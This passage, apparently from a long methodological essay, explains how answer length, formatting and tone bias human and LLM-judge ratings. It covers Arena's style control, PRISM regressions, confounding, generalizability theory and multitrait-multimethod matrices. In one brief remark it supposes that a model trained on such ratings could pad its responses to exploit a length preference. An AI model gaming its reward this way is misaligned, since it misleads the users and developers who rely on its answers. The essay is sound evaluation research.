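Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. Without style control, A's advantage in strength is 0.405. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, so style control reduces the advantage to 0.405 − 0.249 = 0.156, and A's predicted win rate at equal length is 54%.

LMSYS also ran the regression with some of the features left out:

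| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. But the weight for lists more than triples when a regression on the same votes omits length. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the weight for lists then includes some of the effect of length. The weight for length could be inflated in the same way, because the regression omits the content quality of the individual answers.

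The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The results also depend on which features are controlled for. Controlling for formatting alone would have put Claude 3 Opus 8th, and controlling for length alone, 14th.

### What Arena adjusts for now

Arena still uses this method. Arena's *FAQ* gives the ease of adding features for style control as one reason for using the Bradley-Terry model, and the company published the code under its former name, LMArena. Arena releases its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but the default varies. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style has different effects in search than in ordinary chat.

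In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to its regression when it began to count votes from comparisons that interrupt a user's chat with a single model. In these comparisons, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model they had been chatting with. If the site chooses at random which model appears on the left, position is unrelated to quality, and its coefficient is an unbiased estimate of its effect. Answer length is not assigned at random, so its coefficient may partly reflect differences in quality.

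Arena has also tried adding the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression, with Gemini 2.0 Flash classifying tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The original four features had therefore left some tone-related differences in the models' estimated strengths. Neither version includes confident wording, which raised reviewers' scores in the conference-paper experiment, so any advantage a model gets from sounding sure still counts as strength.

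### Adding the rater

Arena estimates one weight for all its voters. At the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a more general framework that describes each score by properties of both the rater and the response. (Magda Dubois, the lead author, is not the Dubois of AlpacaEval.) For scores from 1 to 10 they assume an underlying continuous scale, divided by cutpoints c₁ to c₉:

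logit P(score ≤ j) = c_j − φ, where φ = β₀ + β₁ × rater + β₂ × model

The logit is the inverse of σ and turns a probability back into a number that can take any real value. A lenient rater has a higher φ and so is less likely to give a score of j or less. The cutpoints allow the step from 5 to 6 to be larger than the step from 9 to 10. The regression is Bayesian, so it starts with a plausible range for each coefficient and uses the data to narrow it, which gives every estimate a measure of its uncertainty. When there are many raters, each rater's coefficient comes from a distribution shared by raters of the same type, which steadies the estimates for raters who have given few scores.

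Here "method" means the rater in the β₁ term. In the length-bias example, which uses pairwise preferences, it also means presentation:

logit P(first response wins) = β₀ + β₁[model pair] + β₂[rater] + β₃[rater] × length difference

Each rater has a separate slope β₃, and these slopes vary around a common average. A positive average means raters tend to choose the longer response. The example uses simulated data for two raters, a fictional researcher called Florence and a judge she is checking. Adding length improved the model's predictions, and the slope was positive, particularly for the judge.

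Dubois and colleagues have Florence infer from this that the judge tends to choose longer outputs "irrespective of their intrinsic quality". The equation can't support that inference with real data. Its model-pair term captures the average difference in quality between two models, but the equation has no term for the quality of each response. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the slope on length will be positive even for a judge that chooses only on quality.

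The gap between Florence's slope and the judge's is somewhat more informative if both compare the same responses. Quality is then the same for both, so a judge with a much steeper slope may well favor length. Alternatively, it may be responding to useful details that Florence overlooks. Deciding between these explanations would require a gold label, which is an assessment of content made independently of the ratings. The framework could include such a label as another variable, but the length example does not.

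### Longer answers in PRISM

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) contains the most detailed analysis of this kind on real data. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people around the world chatted with language models. Up to four models answered each participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 participants, 7,978 conversations and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

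It compares only responses to the same prompt:

rating = α(conversation) + Σ β_k × feature_k + μ(model) + π(position) + error

The α term absorbs anything that the responses in one conversation share, including the prompt's difficulty and the participant's severity. The μ term absorbs each model's average rating. Without μ, a model that is both better and wordier than the others would inflate the coefficient for length.

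There are twelve features. Seven are rough textual measures of attributes that the participants had rated for importance in a survey, such as relevance and safety. The other five are properties that the survey did not mention. These are some of the results:

| Feature | Change in rating for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
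| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution markers | +0.05 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 |

Length has the largest coefficient, but it doesn't necessarily explain much of the variance. Differences between models and positions accounted for 19.5% of the variance in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven survey-based measures raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five other features raised it to 25.6%. If the five features are entered before the seven measures, they add 3.6 percentage points instead of 3.0. The difference is small, but it shows that the order of entry affects the result when features are correlated.

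Neither figure measures the share due to presentation alone. The five features include refusal language, but whether a response refuses is surely a matter of content. The model term absorbs any presentation style typical of a model, so part of the 19.5% may reflect that some models always write at length.

In later turns of the conversations, participants rated pairs of answers from the same model. Length still predicted higher ratings, but its coefficient fell to 1.84. The coefficients for relevance, coherence and refusal language also shrank, by 47% to 70%, so the drop is weak evidence about length in particular. Longer answers gained more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. That would make sense if length partly reflected how much an answer covered, because such prompts leave more to cover.

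Longer answers also seemed more factual. After each conversation, participants rated their preferred response on the seven attributes. Responses that were one standard deviation longer than the alternatives were rated 0.09 standard deviations higher for being "factual and informative." Using the response's own length instead of the difference in length raised this to 0.16. A count of numbers and names per hundred words, meant to measure factual content, had almost no relation to perceived factuality (0.01).

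The survey item combined "factual" with "informative", and a longer response can easily be more informative, so the ratings don't show that people mistake length for accuracy. Nobody checked whether the longer answers were more accurate. Participants also gave these ratings at the end of the conversation and only for the answer they had preferred, so a general liking for it could have raised all seven ratings.

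People differ in how much they reward length. The average weight is 0.23, and the weights of individual participants have a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers. In support of this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that participants whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations. A single weight like Arena's subtracts too much from the votes of people who want shorter answers and too little from the votes of people who like a lot of detail. Estimating a separate weight for each person isn't practical here, because the median participant had only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets barely correlated.

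### Credit that belongs to content

The missing measure of content can make the effect of length look several times too large. Suppose the rating R, content quality C and length L each have a standard deviation of 1, and

R = 0.5C + 0.1L + E

The rater cares mostly about content and has a slight taste for length. Better answers also tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.6 between C and L. A researcher who has no measure of content runs a regression on length alone. Responses that are one standard deviation longer are also better by 0.6 on average, so their ratings are higher by

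0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

The regression estimate is four times the true effect. This is confounding, in which one variable's effect is mixed with that of another variable omitted from the analysis. Length appears to explain 0.4² = 16% of the variance in ratings, but the rater's taste for length contributes only 0.1² = 1% on its own, plus 6% that comes from content and length varying together. Collecting more ratings won't correct this, because a larger sample only makes the 0.4 estimate more precise.

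Confounding can also hide a preference for length. If weak models give longer answers, so that content and length correlate at −0.6, the same regression gives 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the rater appears to dislike long answers.

The regressions for Arena and PRISM are better than this, since both include a term for each model that accounts for differences in average quality. They can still be confounded within a model, because its longer answers may also be better. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps might make an answer both longer and better.

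The obvious remedy is to measure content and add it to the regression. With a perfect measure, the regression in the example recovers both true coefficients, 0.5 for content and 0.1 for length. Real measures are noisy, so some confounding remains. If the measure of content has a reliability of 0.8, the coefficient for length is 0.18. With a reliability of 0.5, it is 0.28, nearly three times the true value. Several of the text measures in the PRISM analysis had almost no relation to the quality they were meant to measure, so they probably removed little of the confounding. The 5.56 points for length are therefore best read as an association, and a preference for length itself may account for a small part of it.

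### Subtracting what the extra words said

The opposite error, over-adjustment, occurs when a researcher uses such a coefficient to correct the ratings. Subtracting 0.4L in the example leaves

R − 0.4L = 0.5C − 0.3L + E

The original ratings favour the longer of two equally good responses by 0.1 per standard deviation, whereas the corrected ratings favour the shorter one by 0.3. The correction also makes the ratings a considerably worse guide to content, lowering their correlation with it from 0.56 to 0.35.

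Even if a rater had no preference for length, the regression would still give a coefficient of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the correction would penalise long answers for a bias the rater doesn't have.

Even subtracting the true length effect, 0.1L, lowers the ratings' correlation with content from 0.56 to 0.52, because length was a useful clue to content in this set of responses. A developer who plans to train a model on the ratings may accept the lower correlation. The model could easily exploit even a slight preference for length by padding its responses, and once it had learned to do so, length would no longer be a clue to content.

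Some responses are longer because they contain more information. Suppose a patient asks about a drug, and one answer gives the dose in 15 words while another also lists the medicines it must not be taken with, in 60. Style control estimates how people would vote if the two were equally long. But lengthening the first answer to 60 words would mean adding padding or information, and cutting the second to 15 would remove most of its warnings. Regression on length cannot separate padding from information. In PRISM, where the median response had only 57 words, the researchers' text search found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and requests for shorter ones from 7%. The search missed most such requests, so both figures are too low, but they suggest that many participants valued the additional words.

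The same problem arises with features other than length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Its users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a wait with careful thought, but says an unmeasured variable could also explain the pattern. One candidate is the extra reasoning some models do before answering, which takes time and can improve the answer. Controlling for loading time alone moved the extended-thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th. In direct comparisons on difficult prompts, the thinking versions of Claude models beat the ordinary ones, so on those prompts the adjustment may subtract some of the improvement due to reasoning.

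Tone can also be part of the content. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had typed requests like "Roast me". Adjusting for tone would count the preference for a successful roast as a style effect, even though the user had asked for that tone.

Experiments that vary presentation while holding content fixed avoid the confounding, and their estimates could replace γ in the Bradley-Terry equation. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting for this reason. Researchers could also infer the missing variable from the scores of several judges. If they can do neither, they can still check how much the choice of γ matters. In the earlier example, model A's predicted win rate at equal length is 60% if voters have no preference for length and 54% if the whole coefficient of 0.249 reflects such a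 preference. A stays ahead of B throughout that range. If A had won only 55% of the comparisons, the full adjustment would have put B ahead, and the ranking would depend on how much of the length coefficient reflected content.

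## How can generalizability theory count presentation as a source of variance?

In ordinary rating data, better answers often look better too, which makes it hard to separate content from presentation by regression. Generalizability theory addresses this through study design. Raters score the same content in several presentations, and the analysis divides the variance of their scores among content, presentation, raters and their interactions. In this section, "method" therefore refers to both the presentation of the response and the rater, each with its own variance component. The analysis can separate the effects only of conditions that the study varied.

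### Objects, facets and universes

The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish. In an examination it is the student, and here it is the content of a response. The other conditions that can change from one measurement to the next are facets. Judges, the wordings of their instructions, and repeated runs of the same judge are all facets. Presentation becomes a facet once each piece of content is presented in more than one way.

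The researcher also decides which levels of each facet are acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, describes this as a decision about substance. A judge's instructions can be reworded to give another acceptable level, but adding a criterion creates a different instrument. Likewise, turning a paragraph into bullet points gives another version of the same response, while dropping a caveat changes the response itself. All the acceptable levels together make up the universe. The universe score of a piece of content is the average of the scores it would get from every acceptable judge in every acceptable version. The analysis estimates how well a score from a few judges and versions stands in for that average.

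A facet is random if the levels in the study represent a larger set, and fixed if they are the only levels of interest. A company whose chatbot always answers in one template could treat presentation as fixed, since its users will never see another version. The company would want its ratings to reflect how well the content suits that template. A researcher who wants to know whether the claims are right, however the chatbot words them, should treat presentation as random.

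Treating tasks as fixed or random can greatly change a reliability estimate. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) analysed 120 texts by 30 students of Chinese, who each wrote two stories and two replies to emails. Two human raters and seven AI models scored every text. For the emails, the usual correlation between two raters, which treats the email task as fixed, was 0.85 among the humans and 0.65 among the models. Treating tasks as random lowered the coefficients to 0.54 and 0.29, because many students did better on one email than on the other and these differences now counted as error. The higher figures are correct for someone who cares only about that one email.

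The analysis usually has two stages. A generalizability (G) study estimates the variance components. A decision (D) study uses them to project how dependable the scores would be with different numbers of judges or versions, without collecting new data.

### From mean squares to components

The four planet answers are enough to show how the estimation works, though far too few for a real study. The rater gave the right answer 7 in its plain version and 8 in its polished one, and gave the wrong answer 3 and 5. For each source, the researcher squares the distances of its averages from the overall average, adds them up, multiplies by the number of scores behind each average, and divides by the degrees of freedom, which are one fewer than the number of levels. The result is a mean square:

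MS(content) = 2 × (1.75² + 1.75²) / 1 = 12.25

MS(presentation) = 2 × (0.75² + 0.75²) / 1 = 2.25

MS(residual) = 4 × 0.25² / 1 = 0.25

The residual combines the interaction of content and presentation with random error, because the rater scored each answer only once. Some of this variation also gets into the other mean squares, since averages of noisy scores differ even when nothing else does. On average over many samples, MS(content) equals the residual variance plus twice the content variance, where the two is the number of versions. Subtracting the residual and dividing gives the components:

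σ²(content) = (12.25 − 0.25) / 2 = 6.00

σ²(presentation) = (2.25 − 0.25) / 2 = 1.00

σ²(residual) = 0.25

The variances calculated earlier for these scores, 3.06, 0.56 and 0.06, described only the four answers. The components estimate the variance in a larger population of content and versions, but their shares of the total are nearly the same as before, at 83%, 14% and 3%.

The method subtracts the residual mean square, so an estimate can come out negative. Suppose polish had raised the right answer from 7 to 8 but lowered the wrong one from 4 to 3. The plain and polished averages would both be 5.5, so MS(presentation) would be 0. The residual mean square would be 1, and the estimate for presentation would be (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5. A true variance can't be negative, but the estimate is negative here because the two averages differ less than the residual variation would usually make them differ.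 This happens often when the true component is close to zero.

More subtraction is necessary in a larger design. If n_c pieces of content appear in several versions before n_j judges, the estimate for presentation is

σ²(presentation) = [MS(version) − MS(content × version) − MS(version × judge) + MS(residual)] / (n_c × n_j)

Most researchers replace a negative variance estimate with zero. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) did this in *CyclicJudge*, a study of how to allocate a limited number of judge calls, for the variation among repeated answers by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took the zero to mean that the variation was "negligible relative to the residual", not that the answers never varied. Another option is restricted maximum likelihood, which keeps every variance at zero or above during estimation. It gives the same estimates as the mean squares when no scores are missing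 and no estimate is negative.

### Relative and absolute error

Now suppose that many pieces of content each appear in several versions and every judge scores every version. The variance of a single score has seven components. The values here are invented and add up to 1:

| Source | Component | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.50 | Some content is better |
| Presentation version | 0.05 | Some versions score higher on all content |
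| Content × version | 0.10 | A version helps some content more than other content |
| Judge | 0.12 | Some judges are harsher |
| Content × judge | 0.08 | Judges disagree about which content is better |
| Version × judge | 0.02 | Judges have different tastes in presentation |
| Residual | 0.13 | The three-way combination, plus random error |

Which of these count as error depends on the use of the scores. If the purpose is to rank pieces of content, and all of them appear in the same versions before the same judges, a harsh judge lowers every score equally and does no damage. Only the components that can change the order count. With n_v versions and n_j judges, the relative error variance is

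σ²(δ) = σ²(cv) / n_v + σ²(cj) / n_j + σ²(residual) / (n_v × n_j)

If the purpose is to compare a score with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark for safety, a harsh judge or an unattractive format can change the decision. The absolute error variance therefore includes the other three components:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(v) / n_v + σ²(j) / n_j + σ²(vj) / (n_v × n_j)

The generalizability coefficient is the content variance divided by the sum of the content variance and the relative error. The dependability coefficient uses the absolute error instead. With one version and one judge, the relative error is 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.13 = 0.31, so the generalizability coefficient is 0.50 / 0.81 = 0.62. The absolute error is 0.50, so the dependability coefficient is 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.50.

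### One version per response

Ordinary rating data don't come from such a design. Each response exists in only one version, so an analyst can't separate the effect of a good claim from that of a good layout. Content, version and their interaction merge into a single response variance of 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.65. Presentation is a hidden facet that contributes 0.15 of this, or 23%, but the analyst sees only the total and will naturally read it as variance in quality.

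The main effect of presentation contributes to error here even in ranking, because it cancels only when all the responses share a version, and one chatbot may use headings while another does not. Converting every response to the same plain format would remove the 0.05 but leave the 0.10, and presentation would still account for 17% of the response variance.

Adding judges does nothing about the 23%. It shrinks only the components that involve judges, which for ranking merge into 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.13 = 0.23. Averaging versions divides the 0.15 as well:

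| Versions per response | Judges | Calls per response | Presentation's share of response variance | Reliability across judges | Content's share of the variance in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.74 | 57% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 23% | 0.93 | 72% |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 23% | 0.98 | 75% |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 9% | 0.95 | 87% |

Going from one judge to fifteen raises the reliability from 0.74 to 0.98, but with only one version of each response, content's share of the variance cannot exceed 0.50 / 0.65, or 77%, however many judges there are. Using the same fifteen calls for three versions and five judges gives a slightly lower reliability but a much better measure of content. The response variance is then 0.50 + 0.15 / 3 = 0.55, and presentation makes up 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, of it.

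Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how large a benchmark needs to be, measures the same kind of limit for judges. If one judge scores all the systems in a comparison, the generalizability coefficient can't exceed

σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

however many questions the benchmark contains. On questions from MT-Bench, scored with a generic rubric, the limit was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that included an old model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 for the six current judges alone. More questions cannot average out a judge's particular liking for one system, just as more judges cannot average out a liking for headings that all of them share.

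Dividing a component by the number of levels assumes that the levels are independent. Anand checked this for judges by combining them into groups of two or three and re-estimating the system-by-judge component. The estimates were between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted size, with a median of 1.01. Presentation versions may not be independent, particularly if one language model writes all of them and gives each the same confident tone. If the effects of three versions correlate at 0.5, averaging reduces the 0.15 to 0.10 instead of 0.05, and presentation's share is still 17%.

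### What recent studies varied

Generalizability theory is becoming popular for studying language-model judges, but the recent studies vary almost everything except how the response is written. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) probably comes closest to varying that. It combines four judges with nine prompting strategies, mostly on reference texts written by people. One strategy translates the text into English before the judge scores it, which changes the wording, but the analysis counts this as a way of instructing the judge.

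| Study | Object of measurement | Conditions varied | Where presentation effects go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | Essay | Judge, repeated scoring | Essay |
| Zhu and colleagues | A model's average score | Question, repeated answers, judge | The model's average, repeated answers and the residual |
| Anand | AI system | Question, judge, repeated scoring | System and system × question |
| Song and colleagues | Student | Task, rater | Student and student × task |
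| Kishore (simulated) | Response | Judge, wording of instructions, repeated scoring | Response |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | None specified | Judge, prompting strategy | Unexplained variation |

In the essay-scoring audit of August 2026, the 12 judges each scored all 977 essays three times, with no missing scores. The essays answered eight prompts, so the analysis also includes a term for the prompt.

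| Source | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay prompt | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay prompt | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring | 1,877 | 7.8% |

In a D study based on the table, one score from one judge has a generalizability coefficient of 0.72 for ranking essays across all the prompts. Three scores from the same judge raise it to 0.77, and one score from each of three judges raises it to 0.89. Repeated scoring by the same judge helps little because it doesn't reduce the largest error component, the judges' disagreement about particular essays. For most of the judges, much of the variation that repeated scoring does average out came from the random sampling that Sunkavalli had switched on.

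The 56.7% for essays needs careful interpretation because it includes hidden effects of presentation. Each judge's scores correlated only 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores for the same essays. Noise in the human scores explains part of this gap, but the design provides no way to estimate how much of it is due to presentation.

The audit also reports "version shifts", which are changes in score when a new version of the judge rates the same essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor, and Llama 4 Maverick scored them 71 points lower than Llama 3.3. Scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by 19 from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They are part of absolute error, and a study that uses only one release of a judge can't detect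 them, just as a study with one wording per essay can't detect the effect of presentation.

*CyclicJudge* uses a different object of measurement, the average score of one AI model on a benchmark. Five models answered the questions and also judged all the answers. On MT-Bench, each model answered 80 questions ten times. With one answer per question and one judge for the whole benchmark, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's average. The share is so high because averaging over 80 questions divides the other sources of variance by 80 but doesn't reduce the variance from the judge's severity. Zhu and colleagues therefore rotate the judges, so that each scores an equal part of the benchmark and their average offsets cancel. With five calls per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of resamplings, and rotation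 reduced this to 20%.

In that study, the effect of presentation ends up in three places. If all the judges like long answers, a wordy model has a higher average. If only one judge likes them, the effect goes into the residual, as Zhu and colleagues point out. If a model answers at length one time and briefly the next, the difference counts as variation among repeated answers, along with any difference in content. A model that formats every answer the same way would have no such variation but could still gain half a point from its formatting each time, so the estimates of zero for Gemini and Claude don't suggest that presentation is unimportant for them.

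Anand also measures systems, so a house style counts as a difference between systems. The September 2026 study covers 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. On the three public question sets, response length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. As with the regressions on Arena and PRISM, some of this may reflect longer answers that were actually better. On a fourth set, where the questions specified length and format, the correlation between length and score disappeared.

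In another result, 56% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from differences among configurations of the same model, which hints at how much a model's setup matters. Those differences can't be attributed to presentation, because a new configuration can change what a model says as well as how it says it. Anand varied the order of two responses in a pairwise comparison, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. This is a presentation effect in the everyday sense, but it comes from the order in which the judge sees the responses, not from the responses themselves.

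The judge's instructions have a small effect on average, but the effect varies by judge. Mehrabi and colleagues attribute 8.7% of the variation in over a million scores to the judge, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to the interaction between the two. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Presentation could show the same pattern, with a small main effect and a larger interaction with the judge.

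The hidden facet appears in both applications to language tests. Song and colleagues had raters score "delivery" and "language use" as well as task completion, so some presentation is part of the trait for the first two scores. Presentation is not part of the trait for task completion, but a student who writes elegantly in all four texts would still raise the student component. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient for overall scores was 0.81 among human raters and 0.71 among the models, but neither figure separates what the student said from how well it read.

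Kishore's example, published in November 2026, is the most revealing because its data are simulated, so the right answer is known. Three models score 120 written requests under four wordings of the instructions, five times each. The simulation makes the models, but not the human raters, favour longer requests. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree at about 0.93, but the coefficient for generalizing to other models and wordings is only 0.74. Averaging all the models and wordings raises it to 0.93, and the averages correlate 0.88 with the human scores. This is an excellent result by the usual standards, but the averaged scores still favour longer requests.

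The length bias shows up in the response component, which is 1.089 for the models and 0.871 for the human raters, a difference of about 0.22. The models give 0.23 points more than the humans for each standard deviation of length, which alone would add only 0.23² = 0.05 to the variance. Most of the other 0.17 arises because the longer requests also tend to get higher human ratings, so the bias reinforces an existing difference in quality. A G study of the models' scores would count the whole 0.22 as dependable variation between responses. Kishore found the bias only by comparing the models with the human raters and regressing the difference on length.

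The conference-paper experiment described earlier comes closer to the necessary design, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues had every judge review every paper in every style. They reported average effects, not variance components, but their scores could be used to estimate most of the seven components. With only one review for each combination of judge, paper and style, the three-way interaction could not be separated from random error.

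### A reliability that belongs to the responses

The same merging can happen to the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (September 2026) gives an unusually clear case. Its test set has short answers to science questions, each built from a checklist of ten facts, so the correct verdict on every fact is known. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each fact as present or absent, and 180 answers had a complete set of verdicts.

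A common statistic for such data is KR-20, which reflects how consistently the items on a checklist separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [1 − Σ p(1 − p) / s²]

K is the number of items, p is the share of answers that get credit for an item, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The judge's verdicts gave 0.5223, and the correct verdicts gave 0.5231.

The KR-20 of 0.52 mostly describes the answers, not Haiku's reliability as a judge. Haiku was wrong on only 4.72% of the verdicts, and a perfect judge would have produced a coefficient just as low. KR-20 divides the variance between answers and checklist items. One judge with one set of instructions supplies no variance of its own, so the judge is a hidden facet. In simulations that held the error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

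The near-perfect match is partly luck. Random errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors were clustered, with some answers getting undeserved credit for several facts, and this raised the coefficient again. A preference for presentation would plausibly have the same effect. If a judge is generous to polished answers on every checklist item, its errors make the items correlate more strongly, so KR-20 can rise as the judge becomes less accurate.

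High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, even when a study includes several judges. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with ratings by three experts, Anand increased the panel from one judge to nine and the number of articles from 10 to 50. The generalizability coefficient for systems rose from 0.71 to 0.96. Rank agreement with the experts rose from 0.60 to 0.71 and then stopped improving. The remaining disagreement comes from whatever the judges share with each other but not with the experts, which may include preferences about presentation.

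### How precisely a few versions can measure presentation

A study that adds presentation as a facet will probably use only a few versions, because someone has to check that each rewrite kept the content. That makes some components much harder to estimate than others. In Kishore's simulation, the component for the wording of the instructions was 0.053 (95% CI 0.016 to 0.996), and the component for response by wording was 0.052 (95% CI 0.041 to 0.068). The first interval is much wider because four wordings provide only three degrees of freedom for the main effect, while 120 responses in four wordings provide 119 × 3 = 357 for the interaction.

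*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead* includes a simulation that shows the same problem with three wordings and 210 responses. The true variance component for wording was 0.175, but the estimates from 200 simulated studies had a standard deviation of 0.183, so a single study could easily have estimated it as near zero or twice its true size. A study with three presentation versions would have the same weakness. In the worked example, a few hundred responses could give a fairly good estimate of the interaction of 0.10 but would provide little information about the main effect of 0.05.

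Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings of instructions. If that many rewrites are impractical, a researcher can treat presentation as fixed and compare specific formats, such as bullet points and plain paragraphs. The average difference between two formats is easy to estimate from a few hundred responses, but it gives no information about the effects of a confident tone, a long introduction or any other format that the study left out.

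## What does a multitrait-multimethod matrix show about judges and annotators?

Generalizability theory usually analyses one kind of score at a time, whereas a multitrait-multimethod matrix contains all the correlations among scores for several traits, each measured by several methods. A researcher can use it to check whether correctness scores from two methods agree with each other more than with scores for other traits. In most of this section, "method" means the rater, because each expert or judge is a separate way of scoring the same texts. Towards the end, it means the presentation of the response.

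Campbell and Fiske reprinted a small matrix that shows how the comparison works. The traits are knowledge of mechanical facts and knowledge of electrical facts, and the methods are verbal and pictorial questions:

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | .63 | (.71) | | |
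| Mechanical, pictorial | .61 | .45 | (.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | .49 | .51 | .64 | (.67) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities. The first of Campbell and Fiske's four criteria is that the same trait should correlate across methods, and it does, at .61 for mechanical facts and .51 for electrical facts. Second, these correlations should exceed those between scores that share neither trait nor method, which they do (.49 and .45). Third, they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They don't, because scores on the two subjects correlate at .63 in verbal form and .64 in pictorial form. Someone's score on verbal mechanical questions predicts their score on verbal electrical questions slightly better than their score on pictorial mechanical ones. The fourth criterion, that the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever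 the method, can't be tested here because it needs at least three traits.

The matrix also gives a rough measure of method variance. The two subjects correlate at about .64 within a method and .47 across methods, and the gap of .17 is due to the form of the questions. The remaining .47 is ambiguous, because people who have worked in industry may know both subjects, or some people may be good at the multiple-choice format that all the questions share. Campbell and Fiske called this general factor "uninterpretable" until someone adds traits and methods that differ more. The same ambiguity is the main difficulty with ratings of AI output.

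### Three experts and four traits

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, built such a matrix from SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries. Three experts rated summaries by 17 systems for coherence (whether the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (whether each sentence reads well) and relevance (whether the summary includes what matters). Consistency and relevance mostly concern content, while coherence and fluency mostly concern presentation.

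The correlations are Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Seventeen systems make 136 pairs. If two experts order 122 pairs the same way and 14 differently, τ is 108 / 136 = 0.79. These are the correlations between different experts' scores for the same trait:

| Trait | Experts 1 and 2 | Experts 1 and 3 | Experts 2 and 3 |
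|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Fluency | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

All four traits meet the first criterion, though fluency does so less convincingly. The other criteria depend on the correlations between different traits:

| Traits | Same expert | Average | Different experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
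| Coherence and relevance | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.56 to 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Fluency and relevance | 0.41 to 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Consistency and fluency | 0.44 to 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Consistency and relevance | 0.30 to 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.33 to 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.21 to 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Coherence and consistency | 0.09 to 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.57 | 0.30 |

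Consistency and relevance pass the second and third criteria for every pair of experts. Coherence nearly passes, but expert 1's coherence ranking agrees slightly more with expert 3's relevance ranking (0.72) than with expert 3's coherence ranking (0.69). The difference is only two pairs out of 136, so it would be unwise to make much of it.

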